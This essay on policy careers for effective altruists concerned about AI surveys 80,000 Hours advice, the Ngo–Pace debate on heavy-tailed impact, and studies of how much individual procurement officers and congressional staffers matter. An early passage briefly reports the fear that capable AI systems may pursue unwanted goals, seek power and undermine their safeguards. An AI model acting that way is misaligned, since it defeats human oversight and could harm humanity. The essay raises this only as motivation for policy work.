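# Policy careers for effective altruists concerned about AI: when government work is worth more, and which unusual routes to influence exist

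## What is a policy career, and why do effective altruists consider one?

A policy career is paid work that aims to change what governments do. Some people work inside government, as officials or as staff to elected politicians. Others work outside it, in policy research (working out and publishing what governments should do) or advocacy (persuading decision-makers or the public to support a policy). Most of this work has nothing to do with AI, but since the late 2010s effective altruists have urged one another to pursue policy careers as a way to make advanced AI less dangerous.

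Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with money or a career. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a definition reproduced by Giving Compass, describes it as working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer. He tentatively takes "good" to mean welfare, counted impartially, so that a stranger's matters as much as a neighbour's. For most people, the largest resource is their working life. *Earning to give*, by the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes one way to use it, which is to take a better-paid job than you otherwise would and donate much of the extra. But governments can ban products, fine companies and sign treaties, which donors cannot do, so policy careers appeal to people who think AI will require such measures.

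Effective altruists worry about AI partly because they look for problems that others neglect. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction to the movement, says that work on a neglected problem achieves more, all else being equal, and that such problems usually look odd to outsiders. 80,000 Hours has considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It fears that increasingly capable systems may develop long-term goals nobody wanted, seek power to pursue them, undermine the safeguards around them, and eventually disempower or even kill humanity. It is not certain this will happen, but it is convinced that the risk deserves serious attention. It also worries that people will misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons or run a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

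Governments matter to AI safety for two reasons. First, a company or country that fears losing a race to develop AI has an incentive to cut corners on safety, even if all the competitors would be better off being careful. *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019) treated this as a coordination problem that governments could make worse or help solve. Second, even if researchers find out how to make AI safe, governments may have to require every developer to use the method.

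### What the jobs consist of

Most of the advice concerns the United States, because the federal government has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. The daily work varies a good deal from job to job.

The government of the day chooses political appointees, who normally leave when it does. An American administration has about 4,000 of them. They spend their time setting an agency's priorities, brokering compromises between departments and responding to crises in the news. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, recalled days that could suddenly become "'unbelievably-no-seriously-you-cannot-fathom-the-pressure' levels of intense".

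Civil servants stay when the government changes. They carry out laws and orders, and their work includes designing research programmes, managing defence contracts worth millions, and running experiments in government laboratories. At the Commerce Department, a civil servant might spend the week specifying which chips a company may not sell abroad, or building a test of whether an AI model helps people misuse it. The department's AI testing centre, CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026, handles the second task. The roughly 7,000 members of the Senior Executive Service rank just below the political appointees, and most were promoted from within.

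A congressional staffer works for a single politician, a committee or a party's leaders. Newcomers answer phones and help constituents. After a year or two, many move to legislative work. According to *Congressional staffing* by 80,000 Hours, this involves proposing ideas to the boss, drafting bills, recommending how to vote, helping to choose witnesses for hearings and writing the politician's questions for them. Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that staff did 95% of the detailed drafting and negotiating. Personal staff cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and work more on the text of laws. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, government lawyers draft most bills, so parliamentary staffers work more on questions, amendments and inquiries.

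State officials and legislative staff do similar work on a smaller scale and a more unusual schedule. The Texas legislature, for example, does most of its policymaking in five months every two years. State offices also have fewer people with technical knowledge, so one capable recruit may have more influence there.

Outside government, a think-tank researcher reads, writes and gives briefings on questions such as how to define a dangerous model, whether a proposal could pass, or how quickly AI capabilities are growing. *AI policy and strategy research*, from 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank whose staff began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. When interest grew, they testified to Congress, and CSET's founding director went on to advise the president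 on technology and national security.

An advocate spends less time working out which policies are best and more time getting others to act on them, by meeting officials, building coalitions and persuading voters to call their senators. Many organisations do both research and advocacy, and people move between these jobs. For instance, when a party loses an election, many of its appointees move to think tanks until it wins again.

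### The path of a rule

To see how the jobs fit together, suppose someone wants a rule barring companies from releasing a very powerful AI model until an outside tester has checked whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

The idea might start with a think-tank researcher, who has to settle details that a slogan leaves open, such as which models count, who tests them, and what happens when one fails. The researcher writes a short paper and briefs a Senate committee staffer with whom the think tank has built some trust over the years. Meanwhile, an advocate recruits biologists and security experts to support the idea, because industry lobbyists will tell the same committee that the tests are slow and expensive.

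The staffer then drafts a bill, finds witnesses for a hearing and bargains over the wording with other offices. The committee can amend the bill or kill it. If it survives, both chambers still have to pass it. Bills rarely pass on their own, so the staffer will probably try to attach the text to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. White House appointees advise the president on whether to support it.

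Suppose the president signs a law that orders the Commerce Department to require "adequate" testing of models that pose "serious" biological risk, without defining either word. An appointee at the top of the department decides how urgent this is. Civil servants write the definitions, publish a draft rule and read comments from companies, researchers and advocates. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, can ask for changes. Once the rule is in force, other civil servants check the test reports and investigate companies that seem to have skipped the tests. Staffers on the congressional appropriations committees, which decide spending, influence how many inspectors the department can pay for.

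A state official may have already dealt with these issues. States often move faster than Congress, and their definitions can serve as a model for federal ones. But Congress can override state rules or forbid states to regulate the subject at all.

The later stages attract less attention than the idea or the vote, but 80,000 Hours argues in *AI policy in the US government* that implementation is often the bigger bottleneck. Its example is the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, aimed mainly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally produced fentanyl was by then driving the increase. An AI rule could similarly miss its target if it defined "very powerful" by the models of one year.

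### Counterfactual impact, replaceability and career capital

Effective altruists consider a person's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. So they try not to credit everyone who worked on the testing rule with all of its benefit.

Suppose Maya applies for the committee job that handles the bill. The bill has a 30% chance of passing in a useful form if she gets the job, and a 26% chance if the runner-up does. Maya's counterfactual impact is therefore 4 percentage points rather than 30. The extent to which someone else would have done the same work equally well is called replaceability. If the runner-up were just as good as Maya, her impact on the bill would be zero, however hard she worked and however important the law was, and if the runner-up were better, her impact would be negative.

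The gain from choosing the committee also depends on the job Maya turned down. If she could have added half a point at a think tank, the gain is 3.5 points.

Now suppose the committee will not hire Maya yet. She can take the think-tank job or spend two years answering phones in a senator's office, which would have no effect on the bill but would raise her chance of later getting the committee post from 5% to 30%. Those 25 percentage points, multiplied by the 4-point difference she would make on the committee, are worth 1 point, twice the value of the think-tank job (ignoring any contacts she would make there). Skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs more influential are called career capital, and they are why advisers often recommend dull first jobs. This calculation assumes the bill is still open when Maya reaches the committee.

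Real cases don't come with such percentages. 80,000 Hours advises would-be staffers to look for an "edge" over the typical staffer, such as specialist knowledge, better use of evidence or more attention to the long-term future. But in its article on US AI policy, it admitted that it did not know how much concern about AI alone would improve someone's decisions compared with those of a typical talented official.

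### How the advice developed

The 80,000 Hours podcast began in June 2017 with an interview with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in an episode whose title included the phrase "desperate need" in reference to AI strategists and policy experts (listed in the charity's *Long-term AI policy* archive). In a 2018 exchange, Richard Ngo and Ben Pace disagreed about how good policy careers were, but agreed that such careers are worth much more to people who think strategically and look for non-standard actions.

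*Working in US AI policy*, a January 2019 article by Niel Bowerman, made the full argument for Americans. 80,000 Hours had hired Bowerman as its specialist on these careers. He based the article mainly on conversations with people who, according to the 80,000 Hours announcement, included three senior government officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers, and various advisers, AI researchers and other experts.

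As revised in July 2023, the article gives four reasons to consider a government career. The US government is powerful and likely to be involved in how advanced AI develops. An individual has a reasonable chance of reaching an influential post. Few people in government understand advanced AI, and agencies want to hire people who do. Finally, a government career is a good option even for someone who ends up working on another problem. The article also roughly estimates how many people should try. If at least 20 senior offices are likely to matter, and a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, the number is perhaps 200.

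80,000 Hours also warned that it expected the median person in AI policy to have little social impact. To have a large effect, a person must be in the right place at the right time and have the foresight to act well there, and the problem must be solvable but not about to resolve on its own. 80,000 Hours thought these conditions were unlikely to occur together, but recommended the path because the rare successes could be very large. It strengthened the summary's wording from "a chance" of little impact in 2019 to "a significant chance" by 2023. The 2023 text also advised people to prefer a policy job at a top AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington, at least to begin with.

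Until August 2024, the charity 80,000 Hours ranked technical safety research, the attempt to make AI systems themselves safe, above governance and policy. It then reversed the order, and *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives the reasons. There were many more governance jobs than before, and governments seemed readier to act. People with technical skills were choosing policy because they thought they could do more there. Industry had begun to oppose safety rules, so advocates had more to do. The charity had also become more confident that technical breakthroughs would need supporting policy, both to give researchers more time and to ensure that companies applied the results. It added that technical research would still be the best option for many people. The charity disclosed in the same announcement that its largest funder was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient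 Giving), a foundation that also makes grants for AI governance.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people) go well. That September, AI governance was still at the top of its list of career paths. The ranking was for someone equally suited to every path, and 80,000 Hours cautioned that the best openings in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most openings in a higher-ranked one.

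By then the question had become which policy job to take. The November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, advised readers to build career capital first, work backwards from the issues they thought most important, look for institutions with real power, prepare for policy windows (short periods when change is possible) and consider their own strengths. It also named the offices it thought most promising. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter subscribers a summary titled *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, followed by "Here's how to find one that will." The post still recommended policy careers, but said some roles are much more promising than others. It suggested favouring broad experience over early specialisation in AI, and avoiding long preparation such as a PhD, especially if the key decisions might come within a few years.

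Warnings about harm have also become more prominent. In its career review of US government work, written as the 2026 midterm elections approached, 80,000 Hours lists as a drawback that the risk of accidentally doing damage is higher than in most other governance careers. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service post because promotion takes so long. By late November 2026, 80,000 Hours had added a review of national security careers. In that field, government spending shapes what AI companies build, which gives insiders a chance to press for safer models. But entry is slow, people in these jobs risk lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI, and a recruit may have no colleague whose main motive is AI safety.

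## Is government a good place to look for very large impact?

80,000 Hours expected most policy careers to achieve little, but recommended them because it thought the few successes could be very large. In 2018, Richard Ngo and Ben Pace disagreed about whether government is a good place to look for successes that large.

Ngo and Pace began with a public "double crux" in Berkeley, California, a conversation in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. They did not find one that day. After much more discussion they identified some broader disagreements about where impact comes from, and Ngo wrote them up. He admits that his account favours his own side, because he gave his own arguments many more words and did not put Pace's at full strength. Pace edited the text and endorsed its wording of the disagreements as broadly accurate, though he would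 have written it differently given ten hours. He also said that he was no expert and had spent perhaps 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy as a career.

### Pace's three claims

Pace starts from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme outcomes make up most of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, since the richest people have millions of times more than the typical person, but height is not. A standard formula for such cases is the Pareto distribution, where the chance that an outcome exceeds x is (m/x)^α, m is the smallest possible outcome, and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. If α is 1.16, the top fifth of outcomes make up about 80% of the total and the top hundredth make up more than half, so someone choosing among projects like these should care mostly about the chance of landing in that top hundredth. If α is 3, the top hundredth make up only about 5%, and steady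 competence matters much more. Neither man estimated α for policy or for anything else.

Pace claims that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. The two men discussed Google, Facebook and Wikipedia as possible examples. He also claims that people should seriously try to shift towards high-variance strategies, which have a wide spread of possible results and usually a small chance of a large success. He thought talented people who act on their own initiative could often spot an opportunity to win and then carry out the plan.

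His third claim is that AI policy is a poor place to get big wins or to learn how to look for them. Politicians, for instance, may abandon a project when the public loses interest.

Some people inside government would agree. In the World Economic Forum's *Why governments need to take more risks* (2017), Jon Simonsson, then head of innovation at Sweden's enterprise ministry, says politicians have no incentive to risk public money because it is "too easy to see the short-term political consequences of initiatives gone wrong". But he was talking about public spending on innovation, and a government that avoids risking taxpayers' money may still pass a sweeping law after a disaster.

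Rowell points out a related gap in legal scholarship in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*. Researchers have written a great deal to help policymakers manage catastrophes, but nothing comparable about events with an extreme upside, such as a cure for cancer. This supports Pace if a big win means such an event. But people who worry about AI mostly want to prevent a disaster, and policymakers already have a literature on disasters.

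### Ngo's replies

Ngo accepts that success has become much more heavy-tailed, but thinks it is often a poor measure of impact because successful people and companies are replaceable. MySpace would have become the leading social network if Facebook had not, and Leibniz would have made Newton's discoveries if Newton had not. The replacements would probably have been only slightly worse. In a global market where a product becomes more useful as more people join, a slightly better product can earn vastly more than its rival, so its founders may become enormously rich after making a modest difference to the world. Ngo also thought that the heads of big technology companies had less freedom than they seemed to, because users can leave and regulators can break the companies up.

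One commenter thought this was less true of start-ups than of scientific discoveries. The features a company chooses early on help determine who uses its product, and once the company depends on those users, it cannot easily change. Two equally successful companies could therefore have quite different effects. But the commenter struggled to find a good example and did not find the best candidate, Twitter's format, very convincing.

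Ngo also argued that extreme changes had not dominated the previous fifty years, and that information technology had done little for labour productivity. He withdrew the productivity claim after a reader pointed out that many prominent economists see information technology as a major cause of America's faster productivity growth from the 1990s to the mid-2000s. The retraction weakens his argument that the world has changed little, but not his point about replacement, since other people might have built the same technology.

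On the second claim, Ngo separated high-impact goals from high-variance strategies. A start-up with a crazy idea should probably still run itself conventionally, by joining a well-known start-up programme, raising venture capital and following the standard advice. Reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential) is also an unusual idea, and Ngo found it plausible that people should pursue it by the methods that worked for earlier movements. He expected entrepreneurs to have already tried most of the unusual ways to influence people on a large scale, since they have strong incentives to look for them.

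He saw a tension here, because he also believed that a small group was already having a large influence on existential risk. His tentative answer draws on the economist Tyler Cowen's remarks about famous investors. Cowen said that Ray Dalio made billions from one basic point about real interest rates, and that Peter Lynch bought shares in consumer companies when they were taking off. A person can do very well out of one insight without being likely to have another. So people who noticed early that AI might be dangerous should look for actions that are easy once one accepts that premise, and should not assume they have a general talent for unusual plans. This is a good reason for modesty but a weaker reason to expect ordinary methods to work, because many earlier movements had decades to use them.

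The two men differed most over the third claim. Ngo calls governments "very big levers" because they act on a huge scale and can use force, and he thinks a single new law can be an extreme event. His examples of massive wins driven by governments include space technology, the internet, and the campaigns against smallpox and polio. He adds, more cautiously, the fall in poverty across Asia. If any small group deserves credit for that, he thinks it is Asian governments and leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew.

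These are good examples of what governments can do, but they don't establish how much difference one recruit would make. Officials, like founders, may be replaceable, and Ngo does not ask who would have run the smallpox campaign if its leaders had taken other jobs.

Ngo does give reasons to think that effective altruists could influence governments. They were able and committed, had links to leading universities and technology companies, and had enough money for extensive lobbying. Some had friends who would reach top posts, and he thought their views were correct. One commenter calculated that 1% of American federal lobbying would take about 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year, but thought it would be a mistake to spend so much before anyone knew which policies would help. Effective altruists mainly lacked popular support, which Ngo did not consider crucial for narrow proposals that "pull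 the rope sideways", meaning they move policy in a direction nobody is fighting over. That was easier to believe in 2018 than in 2024, by which time 80,000 Hours was reporting industry opposition to safety rules.

### The disagreements underneath

Ngo and Pace also disagreed about which part of the AI problem is the bottleneck. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical way to make advanced AI safe, but that most such methods would still need careful oversight, and he put the chance of that at "maybe 50-50". Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but expected people to implement one well if they found it.

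Let T be the chance that researchers find a solution in time, and C the chance that people then use it carefully, so that the chance of a good outcome is T × C. Suppose Ngo puts T at 70% and C at 50%, while Pace puts T at 20% and C at 80%. (Only the 50% comes from their exchange.) On Ngo's figures, raising C by 10 percentage points adds 7 points to the chance of a good outcome, and raising T by 10 points adds 5. On Pace's figures, the same increases add 2 and 8. If policy work raises C and technical work raises T, the two men would therefore prefer different careers even if they agreed about heavy tails.

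But policy can raise T as well, by giving researchers more time. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), an essay by an individual donor, starts from pessimism much like Pace's but gives the opposite advice. It puts a "disturbingly high probability" on researchers failing to solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before superintelligent AI arrives, so it favours policy work, above all advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development. With Pace's hypothetical numbers, the chance of a good outcome is 16%, but it would be 28% if a slowdown raised T from 20% to 35%. So doubts about the technical problem count against policy work only for someone who also doubts that governments can give researchers useful extra time.

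The other underlying disagreement was about how fast AI would develop. Ngo gave more weight than Pace to long AI timelines and to a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people over years rather than suddenly. Long timelines give a new recruit time to reach a senior post, and a slow takeoff gives governments time to react.

Effective altruists' views on how quickly AI would advance were apparently shifting in those years, though they disagree about how. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 discussion, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recalled that a few years earlier many in the movement had thought short timelines more likely than not. People had even wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful. He was confident that belief in very short timelines had since declined. Another participant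 remembered things differently, and a third agreed with Garfinkel. If Garfinkel was right, Pace's doubts came from a period when many people around him thought any slow career was a poor choice.

### When a long shot makes sense

A commenter on the exchange suggested that the dispute about high-variance strategies might depend on whether someone is below or above a threshold they want to cross, such as human survival. If being further above the threshold brings no extra benefit, someone below it should seek variance and someone above it should avoid variance.

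Suppose a safe plan adds 1 point for certain, while a risky plan adds 5 points with probability 0.2 and loses 2 points with probability 0.8. The risky plan changes the score by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 points on average, which is worse than doing nothing. Yet someone who starts 3 points below the survival threshold should choose it, because it gives them a one in five chance of surviving, while the safe plan would leave them 2 points short. For someone who starts 1 point above the threshold, the safe plan guarantees survival, and the risky plan has a four in five chance of dropping them below it.

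The same arithmetic gives the chance of survival from any starting point, if reaching the line counts as survival:

| Starting position | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 points short | 0% | 0% |
| More than 1 and up to 5 points short | 0% | 20% |
| From 1 point short to just under 2 points above | 100% | 20% |
| 2 or more points above | 100% | 100% |

The risky plan is better only in the second row. To prefer it, someone has to believe that humanity is losing by an amount the plan could make up.

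The commenter guessed that Ngo might place humanity above the line and Pace below it. The guess fits Pace better than Ngo, who gave careful oversight only even odds and so is very unlikely to have thought humanity was safe.

Someone in the same discussion objected that a higher probability of survival is good whatever the current level, so risk should not be treated as a single step. They proposed a model in which each halving of the risk is equally hard, so going from 32% to 16% takes as much work as going from 16% to 8%. An attempt to halve the risk may also double it. Starting from 32%, success removes 16 points of risk and failure adds 32, so the attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than two times in three. The same threshold applies at any starting level up to 50%. Above 50%, the risk cannot double. At 80%, success removes 40 points and failure adds at most 20, so the attempt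 needs to succeed only slightly more than one time in three. In this model pessimists still have more reason to gamble, but only if they put the risk above 50%.

High risk can also make a success less valuable. Harris, in *Summary*, describes a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for reducing existential risk is weaker the more dangerous the world is. If the risk is the same in every century, people who survive this one can expect about four more centuries on average when the risk is 20% a century, compared with 99 when it is 1%. A pessimist who succeeds at something unlikely to work has therefore gained rather little, unless the success also lowers the risk in later centuries.

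Another question is whether survival is the right goal. The commenter's aim, to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", matches the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which counts any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe as OK. *Against Maxipok*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives a counterexample. Suppose that a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the best case is worth 100, the status quo is worth 99 on average and the world government 95, yet someone who counted only survival would choose the world government.

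*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but that the reasons for expecting this are inadequate. This matters for policy because laws move power from some people to others. A bold plan that put a few officials in charge of all advanced AI might help humanity survive but still leave it with a bad future.

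### The other tail

High-variance strategies are attractive only if the failures do little harm. Pace thought this was true, because most projects have no effect, while a few solve important problems or help people to coordinate. Several commenters disagreed. One suggested that the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken a different form, without the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Another gave the counterexamples of revolutions, campaigns against genetically engineered crops and "perhaps also OpenAI". A third, discussing the fall in poverty across Asia, thought that the leaders Ngo praised had mostly removed bad policies. If so, the example shows not only how much good a reform can do but also how much harm a policy such as communism can do.

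Kokotajlo and Oprea, in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), argue more systematically that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy tail of good outcomes are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harmful ones. One of their new arguments is that anyone who takes on an important project may crowd out a more competent person who would have succeeded, in which case the loss is as large as the success would have been. Suppose success is worth 1,000 points, and a newcomer has a 3% chance of causing a success that would not otherwise have happened and a 1% chance of preventing one that would. The expected gain is 20 points. If the chance of preventing a success is 4% instead, the expected harm is 10 points, even though nothing visibly goes wrong in most cases.

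They also warn against judging a type of work by its best example. If 99 careers each do 1 point of good and the hundredth does 500 points of harm, the group as a whole does more harm than good.

This complicates both sides of the 2018 exchange. If a law can be an extreme event, as Ngo says, it can be an extremely bad one, and the power to compel obedience makes mistakes bigger too. The caution that Pace dislikes in governments will also stop some of those mistakes. Kokotajlo and Oprea point out that stopping someone else's disastrous project is a very large success, and governments can forbid such projects. An official who stops a dangerous plan may do as much good as an entrepreneur with a brilliant one, though that good will probably be less visible.

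### What has happened since 2018

Ngo's most specific case for policy careers depended on long timelines and a slow takeoff. He imagined that "in a few decades" AI systems less general than humans would cause political and economic shocks, perhaps through mass unemployment or large security breaches. Governments would panic, and would turn to advisers who might by then have spent decades working out what to do. (He took the idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that the response to a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around" when it comes.)

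Having those decades to prepare now looks unlikely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Official interest has also not built steadily towards one great panic. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, which gives advice for a low point, suggests drafting blueprints for regulation that could not pass today, so that they are ready if a stunning new capability or a prominent failure revives concern. This is Ngo's plan with much less time to prepare, so it favours people who already have some expertise over those who would need twenty years to acquire it.

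In a 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one sceptic argued that governments will not be leading actors in AI. Governments had to become experts in nuclear technology to build nuclear weapons, but they can buy AI weapons from contractors. Outside the military, countries compete mostly through their economies, and a government that wants AI to increase national income will do better to invest in domestic companies than to build its own systems. The sceptic added that concern about war was a weak reason to enter AI policy, since nobody had shown that working on AI was the best way to prevent one.

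The reply was that governments would become much more active once serious security threats emerged. It also listed things private actors cannot do alone, including setting binding safety rules, making international agreements and spending enormous sums of public money on research.

So far the sceptic has been right about who builds AI. Private companies made the leading models of 2026. Ngo thought a government takeover of a major AI lab was "pretty likely" if timelines were long, but none has happened. But governments can control AI systems without building them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks, according to a Lawfare analysis published that October. Some observers now worry about too much government power over AI, which suggests that they don't see governments as minor actors. Leicht's *Locked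 Down* warns that frontier AI could drift into the hands of the intelligence community or "capricious political appointees", and argues for dividing the power between agencies, the legislature and third parties.

### Where Ngo and Pace agree

Pace also wanted the community of people working on existential risk to be narrower and more committed, while Ngo wanted it to be broader, with a "default" path for people who work better inside a system than outside it. But they agreed that going into policy is much more valuable for someone who thinks very strategically and looks well beyond even the usual unconventional options. They thought such a person would probably find valuable things to do that are not part of a standard policy career.

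This makes sense on either view. If Pace is right, an ordinary policy job rarely leads to a very large success, so anyone who enters government hoping for one needs an unusual plan. If Ngo is right, ordinary jobs are worth having, but less so because the people in them are replaceable. The runner-up for a committee post would also have drafted the bill and found the witnesses, but probably wouldn't have thought of an approach nobody had tried.

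The exchange contains few examples of such a thing. Ngo thought several major AI labs would probably act on good suggestions for coordinating on safety if anyone had any, and the research needed to develop them does not require a government job. A commenter cited Jean Monnet, the French official who helped create the forerunners of the European Union, as someone who had a framework ready when the opportunity came.

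## How much can one official, staffer or lobbyist change?

Ngo and Pace argued about how replaceable people are, but neither offered measurements. Economists and political scientists have measured this, often by following people who change jobs. If an office does better after someone arrives, and the office that person left does worse, the person probably made a difference. If both offices perform as before, the results come from the post, meaning the powers, boss, budget and colleagues that come with the job.

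Suppose a staffer moves from an office that produces 10 bills a year to one that produces 20. The first office's output then falls to 8 and the second's rises to 22. The staffer seems to add 2 bills a year, and the rest of the gap between the offices comes from the two politicians and their other staff. But this compares the staffer with an unfilled job rather than with the runner-up, whom researchers almost never observe. They can instead estimate how much people in similar jobs differ, which limits how much it can matter who gets the job.

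### Russian procurement officers

The largest of these studies, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023), analysed 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. For standard goods such as boots and medicines, a procurement officer's job is to follow the rules and pay as little as possible, so the price is a fair measure of performance. The researchers used the text of the contracts to sort the goods into narrow categories, so that they could compare the prices of similar items.

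The average officer bought for about five organisations, and the average organisation used about five officers, so Best and colleagues could split the logarithm of the price into parts due to the item and date, the officer, and the organisation, plus an unexplained remainder. When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best quarter, the prices it paid fell by 18% on average. Prices fell at the time of the switch, with no sign of improvement beforehand, so improving organisations were probably not just hiring better people.

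Best and colleagues attribute 39% of the variation in prices to officers and organisations together, about half of that to each. The figure comes from comparing the standard deviation of the combined effect (0.49) with that of prices after adjusting for the product and the month (1.28). "Variation explained" usually means the share of variance, which would be only about 15% here.

The better officers saved money without accepting worse service, and their contracts tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns. They seem to have done better mainly by attracting and admitting more bidders. By contrast, when an orphanage in Saratov bought winter boots, the officer disqualified a firm because its application did not give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price.

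According to the same study, bringing the worst quarter of officers up to the level of the 75th percentile, without improving their organisations, would save 4.6% of procurement spending. Doing the same for organisations as well would save 13.9%.

It also supports the view that implementation deserves more attention. For part of the period, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. The rule cut prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. So people designing a rule need to know who will carry it out.

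The 18% figure probably overstates the difference one entrant would make, because it compares the best quarter with the worst, and a person who narrowly wins a competitive job has usually beaten someone of similar ability. Procurement is also very different from most AI policy work. A procurement officer makes many similar purchases, each with a price. A civil servant who writes the definition of a "serious" biological risk may do it only once, and nobody may know for years whether the definition was good. Individual judgement could matter more in that job, since the rules settle less in advance, but this method could not detect it.

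### Congressional staff

Kao and Ji (2025) used a similar approach in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* to study the personal staff of US House members. They had payroll records for about 15,000 staffers from 2016 to 2022, of whom about 2,800 changed offices. No public record shows which staffer wrote which bill, so Kao and Ji inferred each person's contribution from how an office's output changed as staff came and went. Their main measure of output was the number of bills the member co-sponsored from the start.

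One study concludes that staff account for roughly 40% of the difference between offices that produce many bills and offices that produce few. Its main methods give 37% to 49%, and including staff who never changed offices raises the estimate to about 65%. The staff share is only 20 to 25% for getting bills out of committee or through a House vote, stages where committee staff and party leaders have more control. For bills that become law, the share is again about 40%.

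These percentages describe whole teams of up to 18 full-time members. The average staffer adds 1.39 bills per quarter, compared with 14.22 for the average Representative. The median staffer adds almost none, but a few add as many as a Representative does. This looks like the heavy-tailed distribution Pace had in mind. Kao and Ji's fitted curve implies that the top 1% of staffers produce about 85% of what staff add.

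But this is weaker evidence of rare talent than it seems. Only about a quarter of the staff work in legislative jobs at any one time, and others, such as press secretaries, aren't expected to write bills. Kao and Ji also assumed a heavy-tailed curve before they fitted it. When they tried others, including a bell curve, the overall staff share hardly changed, so the data support the 40% much better than the exact shape of the tail. Their preferred curve also rules out negative contributions, so it can't be used to detect a staffer who made an office worse, which is the danger that Kokotajlo and Oprea emphasise.

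How much a staffer changes depends heavily on the post. Kao and Ji estimate that someone in most legislative jobs adds three to four times as many bills as they would in a typical non-legislative job, while a chief of staff adds only 0.3 times as many. A legislative director who becomes chief of staff therefore loses about nine-tenths of their contribution to bill-writing. The promotion may still be worth taking, because chiefs of staff hire people and advise on votes, which a count of bills doesn't include.

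Kao and Ji detect a staffer's effect as soon as he or she joins an office, but can no longer detect it in the quarter after the staffer leaves. They infer that the effect comes from the staffer's work, not from a lasting change in how the office runs. Someone who spends two years on Capitol Hill should therefore hope to leave behind a law, or at least a provision in one, because better office habits will probably not last.

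Kao and Ji also describe staff as highly substitutable, meaning that a team's output is close to the sum of its members' contributions, so a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. This is different from being replaceable, on which their evidence is more indirect. Of about 10 million possible swaps of legislative staff between offices, they found only 897 that would have left both offices better off, after allowing for salaries. This suggests that offices judge staff quite well, in which case the runner-up for a job in a good office was probably good too.

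Staff and Representatives are much poorer substitutes for each other. A skilled staffer adds more when working for an effective Representative, so it matters a lot which Representative a new staffer works for.

It is less clear that experience makes staff better. Kao and Ji found no reliable gain from it, and report that the more productive staffers tend to leave Congress sooner. An earlier study they cite found that experienced staff helped new members and committee chairs, but not the average member. But *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites research by McCrain linking offices with more experienced staff to better legislative results. Either way, offices usually give priority to applicants who have already worked in Congress, so two years of answering phones there may help someone's career even if they learn very little about writing laws.

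Staff influence the direction of policy less than its volume, at least on issues that divide the parties. Kao and Ji estimated the ideology of each office's bills from how members voted on them. Representatives explain about 70% of the left-right differences between offices and nearly all of the differences within a party, where staff tend to pull the more extreme members towards the centre. On less partisan questions, staff explain about 80% of the differences. A staffer could therefore have considerable influence over AI policy if it stays outside the usual party conflict, but would have much less if the parties took sides.

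Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, asked a related question, which was whether members become more alike when staff move between them. They covered seven Congresses, from 1997 to early 2011, and modelled each member's score as

y = Xβ + ρWy + ε

Here y measures a member's behaviour, such as legislative effectiveness, and X contains facts about the member, such as seniority. Wy is the average score of the members who have exchanged staff with that member. If ρ is above zero, members who have exchanged staff are more alike than their other characteristics predict.

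Montgomery and Nyhan found that members of Congress who had shared senior staff, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, were more alike in legislative effectiveness. Their voting records were also more alike, but only when the researchers counted policy staff too. This similarity does not mean that the staffer made anyone more effective, because two members can be equally ineffective. Similar members may also hire similar people. Montgomery and Nyhan tried to test for this by looking at ties through junior staff who had little influence on policy, and at ties that formed only in later years.

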